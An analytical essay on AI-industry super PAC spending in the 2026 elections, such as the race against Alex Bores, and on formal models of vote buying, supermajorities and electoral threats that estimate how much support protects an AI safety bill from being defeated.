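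Leading the Future also gained little from Lasher's win. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that in his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." CNBC's account suggests that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the version Hochul signed, which the network now supports. If so, the industry may find Lasher somewhat easier to deal with. After the result, Leading the Future issued only a generic statement about its priorities. Calvin took this as an admission that the network had not caused Bores's defeat, but it may just have had little to celebrate.

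### How a reply changes the price

A simple model of a contest can put numbers on the effect of a reply. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the race, with strength measured in dollars. Suppose two candidates for an open state legislative seat each start with the equivalent of $500,000 in campaign money, endorsements and name recognition. An outside group then spends an amount *A* against one of them, and that candidate's allies reply with an amount *R*. In millions of dollars, the targeted candidate's chance of winning is

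(0.5 + *R*) / (1 + *R* + *A*).

| Attack | Reply | Targeted candidate's chance of winning | *d* | Attack cost per additional defeat |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0 | 50% | — | — |
| $1 million | $0 | 25% | 0.25 | $4 million |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | 40% | 0.10 | $10 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% | 0 | no effect |
| $4 million | $1 million | 25% | 0.25 | $16 million |

If the candidate's allies don't respond, a $1 million attack halves the candidate's chance of winning, to 25 percent. If they spend the same amount, they cancel the attack. To push the chance back down to 25 percent, the attacker has to make its side three times as strong as the candidate's, which takes $4 million in total. After that, the attacker has to spend three more dollars for every extra dollar the allies spend to keep the chance at 25 percent.

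The table assumes that the allies spend only because of the attack. If they would have spent $1 million anyway, the candidate would have had a 75 percent chance without the attack, and the attacker's $1 million would still have lowered it by 25 points. So an attacker has to guess what the allies would have spent without the attack. In New York, the order of events suggests that the allies were mostly responding to the attack, and Transformer attributes much of the support for Bores to a backlash against Leading the Future. But Public First existed to help candidates like him and would probably have spent something anyway.

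The model can be roughly applied to that race using Kalshi's odds. This assumes that Bores's 10 percent chance in November reflected the candidates' starting strengths, before $19 million was spent for him, $8.1 million against him and $10 million for Lasher. For his chance to reach 31 percent, Bores must have started with the equivalent of about $3.6 million and the rest of the field with about $32 million. If Leading the Future had stayed out and everyone else had spent the same, his chance would have been 35 percent, so *d* is about 0.04 and each additional defeat costs roughly $200 million. With no AI money on either side, his chance would have been only 8 percent.

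On these numbers, the attack hurt Bores a little, but the money spent in response helped him far more. His supporters spent $19 million to raise his chance of winning by about 24 points, or nearly $80 million per additional win. These estimates depend on thinly traded betting markets and on a formula that counts an ad in the last week the same as one in December. The $9 million that Jobs and Democracy spent in the last two weeks didn't visibly help. Bores was roughly tied in the May polls and lost by 4 points.

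AI groups and Bloomberg spent more than $37 million on the race, or about $340 per vote cast, compared with $91 in Illinois's 2nd congressional district. Defenders like these would also make a serious attack on a state legislator more expensive. But they would need to notice the attack in time and have money available, and they could not spend $19 million on every member who supports a bill. In California's Assembly District 67, Ada Briceño's allies spent less than a tenth as much as the groups opposing her.

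### The retreat before November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on the fight over Bores. They then pulled back. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate influence in politics, said the companies had underestimated public anger over data centers and automation.

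Leading the Future gave a different reason. It considered primaries a better place to build candidates' name recognition and influence their views on AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. This explanation is convenient for a group that had become a liability to some of the people it supported, but it is consistent with the field experiments on general elections. Both explanations may be true, since public anger would make an industry endorsement more harmful in a close race and weak persuasion would make it less useful.

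Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network still spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The main exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Much of that money arrived in the final weeks, so the share going to contested races probably ended up above 5 percent.

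Buckhout and Flint, two primary winners whom the network had backed cheaply, also lost to Democrats in November. Each had received more than $500,000 in support, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Winning a nomination cheaply is much less useful in a district that the other party can win.

Guardrails Alliance, on the other side, did attack an incumbent, spending over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. The money may have contributed to his defeat, but the result can't be used to estimate *d* without evidence of how vulnerable he was beforehand.

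Leading the Future finished the election cycle with just over $20 million and said it would continue in 2028. That would cover about 40 open primaries at the prices it paid in Texas, but only two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

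## How many supporters make unseating a majority too expensive?

Defeating one legislator stops a bill only if the bill had no votes to spare. Each extra supporter adds another race the opponent must win, so at some point breaking the majority costs more than stopping the bill is worth to the opponent. For the 118-member Illinois House and an opponent willing to pay $50 million, that point is between 62 and 112 supporters under a simple formula, depending on the other assumptions. The top of that range falls to about 77 if the opponent has only one election to break the majority.

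### Why a bigger majority can be cheaper to hold

The formula adapts a theory about bribes. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, imagined two lobbies that pay legislators for their votes. Nearly all earlier theories had predicted or assumed that a lobby would buy a bare majority, since any further votes looked like wasted money. Groseclose and Snyder showed that a larger majority can cost less if the losing side always gets a last chance to attack it. The contest has three steps:

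1. The bill's backer offers payments to as many legislators as it likes.
2. The opponent sees those offers and makes its own.
3. Each legislator takes the better deal, counting any personal liking or dislike for the bill, and the chamber votes.

The opponent targets the supporters who are cheapest to unseat and stops once the bill is one vote short. The backer therefore has to ensure that unseating the cheapest group large enough to block the bill would cost as much as the opponent is willing to pay.

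Suppose a chamber has 101 members who don't care about the bill, and the opponent would pay up to $10 million to stop it. If the backer buys a bare majority of 51, the opponent needs to win over only one of them. Each of the 51 must get $10 million, because the opponent could spend its whole budget on any one. With 60 supporters, the opponent needs to win over ten, so $1 million each is enough.

| Supporters | Members the opponent must win back | Payment to each supporter | Total cost to the backer |
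|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51 | 1 | $10 million | $510 million |
| 52 | 2 | $5 million | $260 million |
| 60 | 10 | $1 million | $60 million |
| 76 | 26 | $385,000 | $29 million |
| 101 | 51 | $196,000 | $20 million |

The 52nd supporter costs $5 million but halves what the backer must pay each of the other 51. In general, if *S* members support the bill and it needs *q* votes, the opponent must win back *S* − *q* + 1 of them, so the backer must pay each supporter the opponent's budget divided by that number. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, give the same expression in their formal statement of the model. The backer pays equally committed members the same amount because the opponent would avoid anyone who cost more.

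### Members who dislike the bill

In that example, the backer spends least by buying every member. That changes if members dislike the bill, because the backer has to compensate each of them for voting yes on top of the protective payment. If each member needs $1 million in compensation, the cheapest coalition has 72 members and costs about $105 million, compared with $561 million for a bare majority and $121 million for the whole chamber. If each member needs $5 million, the cheapest coalition shrinks to 60 members and costs $360 million.

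In Fehrler and Schneider's formula, a chamber has *N* members who each dislike the bill by an amount *b*, and the opponent has a budget of *W*. The backer's best coalition is large enough that the opponent would have to win back about √(*W*(*N* − 1)/2*b*) members to defeat the bill. This coalition grows with the opponent's budget and shrinks as members' dislike of the bill increases. If even the cheapest coalition costs more than the bill is worth to its backer, the backer pays nobody.

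Sponsors of AI safety bills can't legally pay for votes, but they can offer doubtful colleagues amendments or help with other bills. Amendments that weaken a bill may win supporters and also give the industry less reason to fight it, though the resulting law does less.

Later work corrected the theory without overturning it. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out exactly when a lobby should buy a bare majority and when it should buy everyone, and found that one of the original paper's conditions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, but said the condition still holds if the winning lobby leaves some members of its coalition unpaid, as it might when those members already like the bill. A more recent model by Louis-Sidois and a coauthor also predicts oversized coalitions. In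 that model, members vote simultaneously, and a buyer who wants to be certain of passing a proposal has to bribe at least 50 percent more of them than the proposal needs.

### Does anyone behave this way?

Big majorities on real bills are poor evidence for the theory, since a bill can win one just because it is popular. Fehrler and Schneider tested the theory in a laboratory instead, with 162 students in Zurich. The students played the two lobbies, and a computer played seven legislators who always took the better offer. The backer earned 300 points for passing the bill. The experimenters varied how much the opponent earned for blocking the bill and how strongly the legislators disliked it.

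| Opponent's prize | Each legislator's dislike of the bill | Predicted coalition | Average coalition when the backer won | How often the backer won |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |

In theory, the backer should have won every time. The students bought more than a bare majority of votes and mostly changed the number in the predicted direction, but they often got the amounts wrong. In the last case, where a safe coalition would have cost 238 of the 300 points, about a third of the backers offered nothing.

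Some opponents also won by paying more than their prize was worth. This happened in 36 percent of the cases where the opponent won against the prediction. A company or donor who hates losing could do the same, even if the majority were large enough to deter a careful investor.

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman criticized the assumption that one lobby moves first, since nothing prevents both from approaching legislators at once. Fehrler and Schneider therefore ran a version with simultaneous offers. Large coalitions still appeared, but the original predictions explained only 10 percent of the variation in the number of bribes, down from 42 percent. Assuming that one side moves first is reasonable for an election after a vote, because the opponent can see who supported the bill before choosing whom to attack. But a supporter's allies can respond to the attack, so the opponent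 doesn't always move last.

### Replacing the bribe with an election

An opponent working through elections still has to change *S* − *q* + 1 votes, but it pays for mail and ads instead of paying the legislators. One serious campaign costs *c*. It raises the chance that the supporter loses by *d*, and the new member votes the other way with probability *r*, the replacement factor. On average, each changed vote therefore costs *c*/(*d* × *r*). If stopping the bill is worth *V* to the opponent, removing legislators stops paying when

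*S* > *q* − 1 + *V* × *d* × *r* / *c*.

In the bribery model, a bill's backer can make supporters more expensive to buy off by paying them more. In elections, the cost of unseating a supporter depends mostly on the district, so the backer's main protection is to find more supporters.

The Illinois House needs 60 votes to pass a bill. Here *c* is $190,000, about what Meta spent per candidate in the House primaries there. The other three numbers are assumptions that favor the bill's opponent. A *d* of 0.2 is the top of the plausible range for an incumbent with a credible primary opponent. An *r* of 1 means every replacement votes against the bill. A *V* of $50 million is close to what Leading the Future spent nationwide in this election cycle.

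Each changed vote then costs $950,000. To break a majority of 111, the opponent has to change 52 votes, which costs $49.4 million. With 112 supporters, it has to change 53 votes, which costs $50.4 million, more than defeating the bill is worth to it. So unseating the majority becomes too expensive when 112 of the 118 members support the bill, and hardly any contested bill could get that many.

If only half of the replacements vote the other way, each changed vote costs twice as much and the threshold falls to 86 supporters. If *r* is 1 but a race costs $5 million, somewhat more than one committee spent on a hard-fought open seat in California, each changed vote costs $25 million and the threshold is 62.

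The opponent can also target the state Senate, where a bill needs 30 of 59 votes. If a race costs twice as much in the larger Senate districts, the threshold is 56 supporters, about the same share of the chamber as in the House. But only 39 Senate seats were on the ballot in 2026, compared with all 118 House seats, so the other 20 senators could not be unseated until a later election.

Repealing a law is slightly harder than blocking a bill. To block a bill in the Illinois House, an opponent has to reduce the bill's supporters to 59. To repeal a law, the opponent needs 60 votes, so the law's supporters have to fall to 58. The repeal must then pass the Senate and survive the governor's veto.

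### How will the replacement vote?

The replacement factor depends heavily on the kind of election. If a November defeat hands the seat to the other party, the new member will probably vote differently on many things. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) examined how often members of the US House voted with the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. The Chamber scored each member from 0 to 100 on its 12 to 20 top-priority bills in each Congress. Changing the party that held a seat moved the score by more than 30 points, while an extra $60,000 in contributions from corporate committees moved it by at most 2.

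So business groups have much more to gain from changing who holds a seat than from giving money to the person already in it. But the 30-point gap isn't an estimate of *r*, because *r* starts from a member who is known to have voted the wrong way. Suppose Democrats vote with the Chamber on 40 percent of its bills and Republicans on 70 percent. If an average Republican replaces a Democrat who voted against the Chamber on a particular bill, *r* is 0.7 rather than 0.3.

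Most state legislative districts are safe for one party, so a bill's opponents would usually have to unseat a supporter in a primary. The replacement comes from the same party and may well support the bill too. Micah Lasher, who beat Alex Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, for example. If 90 of the 118 Illinois House members support a bill and a replacement is as likely to support it as a randomly chosen member, *r* is only 0.24.

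That also means *r* should fall as support for a bill grows. With *r* set to the share of the chamber that doesn't support the bill, the threshold in the first example drops from 112 to 78. But treating challengers as randomly chosen makes *r* too low, since an outside group can look for challengers who share its views. The group then has fewer challengers to choose from, and those who oppose the bill may be weaker candidates, so it may have to accept a lower *d* to get a higher *r*. AI groups also can't count on candidates' gratitude, as Leading the Future found with Byron Donalds in Florida.

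### One election allows only so many defeats

The threshold of 112 has a serious problem. If each attack has a 0.2 chance of changing a vote, changing 52 votes takes about 260 attacks, but only 111 members support the bill. The opponent would need to attack every remaining supporter in three consecutive elections and keep every seat it gained.

The formula also relies on averages, but an opponent gains nothing if it falls one vote short, and it has to pay for election attacks whether or not they work. If a bill has 62 supporters, the opponent has to change three votes. Attacking 15 supporters costs $2.9 million and changes three votes on average, but has only a 60 percent chance of changing at least three. For a 90 percent chance, the opponent has to attack 25 supporters, which costs $4.8 million.

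To calculate a threshold for a single election instead, suppose the opponent can attack each supporter once, the results don't affect each other, and it will attack whenever the chance of success times *V* exceeds the cost. With 77 supporters, it must change 18 votes. Attacking all 77 costs $14.6 million and has about a 27 percent chance of succeeding. A 27 percent chance of winning $50 million is worth $13.5 million, which is less than the attack costs. With 76 supporters, the chance rises to about 35 percent, which is enough to justify the cost.

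The table gives both thresholds for the Illinois House. Where a row doesn't mention a quantity, it has the value from the first row.

| Assumptions | Price of a changed vote | Threshold from the formula | Threshold for one election |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *c* = $190,000, *d* = 0.2, *r* = 1, *V* = $50 million | $0.95 million | 112 | 77 |
| *r* = 0.5 | $1.9 million | 86 | 68 |
| *d* = 0.06 | $3.2 million | 75 | 65 |
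| *d* = 0.06 and *r* = 0.5 | $6.3 million | 67 | 63 |
| *c* = $5 million | $25 million | 62 | 61 |
| *V* = $10 million | $0.95 million | 70 | 66 |
| *V* = $500 million | $0.95 million | none | 84 |

In the formula, doubling *V*, *d* or *r* has the same effect as halving *c*, so the least certain quantity matters most. *V* is the least certain, followed by *d*, whose plausible range for incumbents is 0.01 to 0.20. With the numbers in the first row, an opponent willing to pay more than $56 million could afford to unseat any majority, because that is what it would cost even if the House were unanimous.

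In a single election, halving *d* or *r* lowers the threshold from 77 to 68, while halving *V* lowers it only to 74. Even an opponent with ten times as much at stake can't attack more supporters than there are. It could spend more on each race, but that helps only if the extra money keeps raising *d*. Jaime Andrade's defeat despite heavy outside support suggests that extra money may not do so.

With the central guess for *d* and an even chance that a replacement votes the other way, 63 supporters would be enough in one election, only three more than the bill needs to pass. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because the results of real races aren't independent. If voters turn against a party or the bill, many of the bill's supporters could lose together. This makes many defeats more likely than the calculation implies, and a majority of 63 less safe.

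### The cheapest targets go first

Some legislators are also easier to unseat than others. Suppose ten of a bill's supporters are vulnerable (*d* = 0.2), another 30 face a credible challenger (*d* = 0.06), and the rest are nearly safe (*d* = 0.01). If every replacement opposes the bill and a race costs $190,000, changing a vote costs $950,000 in the first group, $3.2 million in the second and $19 million in the third.

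Attacking all ten vulnerable members costs $1.9 million and changes two votes on average. Attacking the next 30 costs another $5.7 million and changes 1.8 more. After that, each additional member costs $190,000 to attack, for a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing a vote. If *V* is $50 million, the attack stops being worth the money in a single election at 66 supporters, compared with 77 when every supporter is equally vulnerable.

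This example may still overstate how easily the opponent could unseat supporters. Few Democratic incumbents in the California Assembly faced another Democrat in November 2026, and recruiting a challenger takes time as well as money. But some supporters retire at every election, and *d* is higher in the open seats they leave, so a patient opponent would start with those seats.

The first few changed votes are therefore much cheaper than the average. A bill that passes with exactly 60 votes is very vulnerable, because the opponent needs to defeat only one more supporter and can choose the weakest of the 60. At $950,000 per changed vote, the attack would be worthwhile even for an opponent with a few million dollars at stake.

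An opponent who wants to persuade members instead of replacing them would choose different targets. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that a lobby should pay the most to legislators who are slightly opposed to what it wants, and little to those with strong views. For a company fighting an AI bill, the slightly opposed legislators are the bill's lukewarm supporters. They may hold safe seats, and the bill's most committed sponsor may be easier to unseat than they are.

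### What is stopping a bill worth?

Nobody outside the companies knows *V*, and even they may not have a firm figure. *V* would include the cost of complying with the bill, any sales lost to delays, and the chance that other states copy the law. Blocking a bill that only requires companies to publish safety plans should be worth much less to them than blocking one that could keep a model off the market.

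Companies' political spending can be a misleading basis for an estimate. In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why they spent so little. American campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while the government decisions supposedly for sale were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Ansolabehere and colleagues (2003) found the same gap three decades later. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts.

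Their most striking example is an earlier study's estimate that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a member's vote. The study also estimated that without this money the House would have rejected the industry's subsidy in 1985 by 210 votes to 203. The subsidy actually passed by 267 to 146. At $3,000 each, the 64 extra votes cost $192,000, and the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. If such returns were available, every company would try to get them. Yet only 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies had a political action committee, which they needed to give to federal candidates.

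Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is done for much the same reasons as giving to charity, not as an investment. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of $115 each. Since politicians could raise money from them, companies had little leverage. The 2002 draft also reviewed nearly 40 articles on contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. The sugar result is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than a real bargain that everyone else missed.

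That research predates *Citizens United*, and it mostly concerns capped gifts to candidates, not the outside spending that AI companies have funded. But the puzzle is still a reason not to treat what a company spends as the value of what it wants. A company that would gain $1 billion from blocking a bill might spend nothing if it thought the ads wouldn't work. The $40 million that Meta left in its state committees reflects its view of *d*, *r* and *c* as well as *V*, so *V* could be far higher than $40 million, or lower for any single bill.

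Companies also have a reason to leave the spending to each other, because all of them benefit if one pays to unseat the majority. If a bill would cost five AI companies $10 million each, blocking it is worth $50 million to them together but no more than $10 million to any one of them. Unless they agree to split the spending, the threshold for the Illinois House is 66 supporters instead of 77 in a single election, and 70 instead of 112 in the simple formula.

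Companies can share the cost through a super PAC, but sharing is hard to sustain. Two of Leading the Future's donors declined to give again, and Meta ran its own committees. The companies also don't all want the same laws. A company that pays to defeat a safety bill's supporters can't expect help from Anthropic, which funds a group on the other side.

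## When does attacking one legislator to warn the others stop paying?

An opponent doesn't need to unseat a majority if one defeat frightens enough of the other supporters into changing sides. Suppose an AI bill has *S* supporters, and a fraction *f* of them drop it after watching a colleague lose. That leaves *S*(1 − *f*), so a bill that needs *q* votes survives when

*S* ≥ *q* / (1 − *f*).

The table applies this to the Illinois House, where a bill needs 60 of 118 votes.

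| Share of supporters who switch (*f*) | Supporters needed beforehand |
|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 86 |
| 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 120, more than the chamber has |

Each figure rises by one if the defeated member's replacement also votes against the bill. Democrats won 84 House seats in November, so a bill that all of them supported could lose 24 votes and still pass. It would pass without any Republican votes even if *f* were about 0.28.

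The 2026 results can't be used to estimate *f*. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores over an AI law, but he was running for Congress, and no published account describes a similar attack on a state legislator seeking re-election. Legislators who drop a bill out of fear also have little reason to say so. The values in the table are assumptions.

### One race instead of many

The formula doesn't contain the price of a race, *c*, because the opponent pays for one defeat and the other votes change for free.

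In the earlier calculation, 77 supporters were just enough to deter an opponent willing to pay $50 million. If *f* is 0.3, a single legislator's defeat would make that bill lose 23 votes and fail. With an effect on defeat (*d*) of 0.2, one defeat costs $950,000 on average at $190,000 a race, and $25 million at $5 million a race. The bill loses the same 23 votes in both cases.

The replacement factor, *r*, drops out too. Bores's defeat could frighten other legislators even though the man who beat him had also backed the RAISE Act.

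The price does affect whether the warning is worth attempting. Suppose an attack frightens other members only if it defeats its target. The attack then pays if its cost, *c*, is less than *V* × *d* × the chance that a defeat would scare enough members to stop the bill, where *V* is the value of blocking it. With a *V* of $50 million and a *d* of 0.2, a $190,000 attack pays if that chance is above 2 percent, while a $5 million attack pays only if it is above 50 percent. With a *d* of 0.06, the central guess for an incumbent, the $190,000 attack pays only if the chance is above 6 percent, and the $5 million attack never pays.

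So in a state with cheap races, a warning can be a reasonable gamble even for an opponent who doubts that it will work. But it could backfire if the targeted legislator survives a well-funded attack, because the others would see that survival is possible, and *f* might then be zero or even negative.

### A legislator's own calculation

A legislator who has watched a colleague lose will want to know how likely she is to be next. That depends on how many races the outside spender can afford. Cheap races matter most here because they let the spender target more legislators.

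An opponent with a budget of *B* can attack *T* = *B*/*c* members. If it picks them at random from *S* supporters, each has a *T*/*S* chance of being a target, and a *T* × *d*/*S* chance of losing her seat as a result. Let *L* be what losing the seat would cost her, and let *b* be the benefit she gets from backing the bill, such as credit with voters or the satisfaction of voting as she thinks right. Backing it is worth the risk when

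*S* > *T* × *d* × *L* / *b*.

If *L*/*b* is 10, the seat is worth ten times as much to her as backing the bill, so she would accept up to a 10 percent risk of losing the seat to back it.

Let *B* be $20 million, about what Leading the Future had left after the election, and *d* be 0.2. At $190,000 a race, the opponent can attack 105 members, and by the formula, the bill needs more than 210 supporters. Even if all 118 members of the chamber backed it, each would run an 18 percent risk of losing her seat, so no number of supporters is enough. At $5 million a race, the opponent can attack only four members, and nine supporters are enough. With the 60 supporters the bill needs to pass, each would run a risk of just over 1 percent.

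These results are sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. The budget is $20 million in every row.

| Price of a race | *d* | Risk a supporter will accept (*b*/*L*) | Members the opponent can attack | Support is safe with |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $190,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 105 | no number |
| $710,000 | 0.2 | 10% | 28 | more than 56 |
| $5 million | 0.2 | 10% | 4 | more than 8 |
| $5 million | 0.2 | 1% | 4 | more than 80 |
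| $190,000 | 0.06 | 10% | 105 | any number |
| $710,000 | 0.06 | 1% | 28 | no number |
| $5 million | 0.06 | 1% | 4 | more than 24 |

The price of a race varies enough within Illinois alone to change whether a majority is safe. No majority is safe at $190,000, Meta's average there, but any majority big enough to pass the bill is safe at $710,000, the highest known total for a House race. The result changes between about $340,000 and $670,000 a race.

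The budget makes no difference in the row that combines a *d* of 0.06 with a 10 percent acceptable risk. Even a legislator who knew the group would attack her would run only an extra 6 percent risk of defeat, so she would back the bill alone. A lukewarm supporter who accepts only a 1 percent risk is much easier to frighten. Nobody has good figures for *b*/*L*, and it probably varies a great deal within any one majority.

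A bigger budget, like a lower price per race, lets a group attack more members. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on congressional candidates. If a group spent that much on one state's legislature, at $5 million a race, it could attack 25 members. With a *d* of 0.2 and an acceptable risk of 10 percent, support would be safe above 50 members, which is still fewer than the bill needs to pass.

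Switching sides can also be risky. A month before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the super PAC was targeting candidates of both parties who had AI industry backing. It chose competitive districts and, as far as is known, wasn't punishing members for abandoning a bill. But if a legislator thought that dropping the bill carried a 3 percent risk of defeat, she would accept a 13 percent risk, rather than 10 percent, for backing it. At $710,000 a race, the number needed for safety would fall from more than 56 to more than 43.

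### Two stable outcomes

At $710,000 a race, with a *d* of 0.2, the opponent can attack 28 members. If a legislator expects 80 members to back the bill, she puts her own risk of losing her seat at 7 percent, which is less than the 10 percent she would accept, so she backs it too. If she expects only 40 supporters, the risk is 14 percent and she doesn't back it. Her colleagues are making the same calculation, so support grows or disappears depending on how much of it everyone expects. Either outcome can last, because no member gains by changing her mind alone.

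Economists call this a coordination problem, and *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) models one involving bribery. A lobbyist wants a law that voters dislike. If the law passes, voters blame the whole legislature, so a member suffers equally however she voted. If it fails, they blame only the members who voted for it. A member who expects the law to pass may therefore vote for it in return for almost nothing, while one who expects it to fail will refuse unless the bribe covers the blame. Passage and failure are both stable outcomes unless the lobbyist can afford to compensate every member it needs for taking the blame alone. If it needs 60 votes and each member would require $100,000 in compensation, the total is $6 million.

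In the AI case, the lobby wants the bill to fail rather than pass, but members have the same reason to guess what their colleagues will do. This gives a bill's sponsors a reason to collect commitments privately and announce them together, instead of asking members to come forward one at a time. An opponent would rather have members come forward separately, and a rumor that ten of them are wavering could have some of the effect of an attack at no cost.

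Real legislators don't all accept the same risk, so support could also shrink in stages. Suppose the risk that a bill's supporters would accept is spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. The opponent has $20 million, races cost $1 million, and *d* is 0.2. If the bill starts with 90 supporters, the opponent can attack 20 of them, so each supporter runs a 4.4 percent risk of being attacked and losing her seat. The 20 most cautious members drop out. That raises the risk for the remaining 70 to 5.7 percent, so another five or six leave, and this continues until about 60 supporters remain, just enough to pass the bill.

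If the bill starts with 75 supporters, it eventually loses all of them. Twenty leave in the first round, seven in the second and four in the third. The losses then grow again, because each departure puts the remaining supporters at more risk. Under these assumptions, the same happens to any bill that starts with fewer than 80 supporters.

A fixed *f* therefore understates the danger when supporters watch each other closely. In the example with 90 supporters, 22 percent drop out at first, so the simple formula gives the bill a safe 70 votes. But the example may exaggerate the danger, since legislators don't recalculate their risks this precisely, and a vote may take place before the later rounds.

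### Threats that nobody carries out

If a threat works, the opponent doesn't have to spend anything. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) uses this to explain why companies spend so little on politics compared with what they get from it.

In their model, two candidates compete for a seat, and an interest group cares about one policy, not about who wins. Its gifts to each candidate can depend on what both promise. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so the group gets as much support as an ordinary $12,000 gift would buy. The weaker candidate also has a reason to support the policy, because the group can give his rival another $8,000 if he refuses. Campaign finance reports would show only the $2,000.

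The group can use one reserve to threaten many candidates at once. In the 1998 elections, the sugar industry's 17 political action committees gave $1.2 million to House candidates and kept $800,000 in reserve. If the industry could have used the whole reserve against any one of the 435 House winners, its threats would have added up to $348 million. Legal limits on gifts to candidates lowered that total to about $48 million, still 40 times what the committees gave. Those limits don't apply to outside spending, so Chamon and Kaplan expected *Citizens United* to increase the influence of interest groups even if large groups spent less.

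Adding up the threats in this way makes sense only if legislators defy the group one at a time, so that each has to worry about the group's whole reserve. If 60 members defy a group with $20 million, it can spend an average of $333,000 against each. That would pay for a serious campaign in an Illinois House district, but it is less than a tenth of what Grow California spent on its biggest California races. The threat therefore weakens as more supporters hold together, and it weakens much faster where races are expensive.

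Chamon and Kaplan's evidence for their theory is indirect. In US House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. In races where the winner got 51 percent or less of the two-party vote, giving to both candidates made up only 7 percent of these committees' money, while standard models predict an even split. The same committees gave more to candidates who won easily than to those in close races, as the theory predicts. But a donor who only wanted access to the likely winner would give in much the same way without threatening anyone. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are "hard to document."

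The paper's best anecdote is about the tobacco industry, whose committees gave 49 percent of their money to Democrats in 1990 but only 21 percent in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits that hurt the industry. That looks like retaliation, though the industry may simply have preferred Republicans by then. The model leaves out primaries, where an attack on a safe legislator would have to take place.

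### Why carry out the threat at all?

By the next election, the vote on the bill is over. Money spent against a supporter can't undo it, so a legislator might reasonably doubt that the group will bother. Punishing her helps the group only if it affects later votes.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a pressure group that asks a series of officials for favors, one after another. The group can offer each official money and can punish a refusal, though punishing leaves the group itself worse off. The officials suspect that the group might be "tough," meaning that it punishes every refusal anyway. An ordinary group has a reason to act tough, because officials who fear punishment accept smaller bribes. After the last official there is no one left to warn, so an ordinary group doesn't punish that official for refusing.

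In one of the paper's examples, the group loses 1 from a punishment and the official loses 1.3. By the paper's formula, with ten officials left, including the one who refused, the group will punish every refusal if officials see at least a 0.1 percent chance that it is tough. That threshold rises to about 6 percent with five officials left and 77 percent with two.

By this logic, attacking one legislator is most useful to a group that expects to fight many more bills. AI companies face bills in dozens of states, and both Leading the Future and California Leads have said they will continue in 2028. The attack would make little sense for a group formed to stop one bill and then close. It also makes less sense as donors withdraw, since legislators have less to fear from a group that may be unable to afford the next race.

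The model probably overstates how widely a reputation for punishing officials deters others. It assumes that all officials face the same punishment, but a legislator in California has little reason to judge her own risk by a $190,000 race in Illinois. It also assumes that officials decide one at a time, so they can't protect each other by refusing together.

### Offers tied to the deciding vote

A large majority might still be no protection if the opponent could make more elaborate offers. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how, using the example of three neighbors who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and build on it, which all three would hate. The sale needs two of their three votes.

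The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, and full compensation if that vote is decisive. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbor can't change the result, so she gains a penny by voting yes. If they split, her vote decides the result, and the compensation covers her loss. Voting yes is therefore better for her however the others vote. All three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for its low price plus three pennies.

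This works for a group of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. In theory, the opponent of an AI bill could make the same offer to 90 supporters, promising each a token favor for voting no and full compensation if her vote alone kills the bill. All 90 would vote no, and the opponent would owe only the tokens. Having more supporters wouldn't prevent this. Neither would letting them talk to each other, because each does better by voting no even if all the others keep a promise to back the bill. In the coordination problem, by contrast, an informal agreement can hold because a legislator wants to back the bill if she expects the others to.

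Dal Bó found that the trick stops being nearly free when members care about how they themselves vote as well as whether the bill passes, for instance because constituents will hold the vote against them. If each neighbor puts the harm from the sale at 10 and the shame of voting for it at 1, the developer can get all three votes by covering only the shame, for about 3. If the harm is 1 and the shame is 10, the cheapest way to win is to compensate two neighbors for both, which costs 22.

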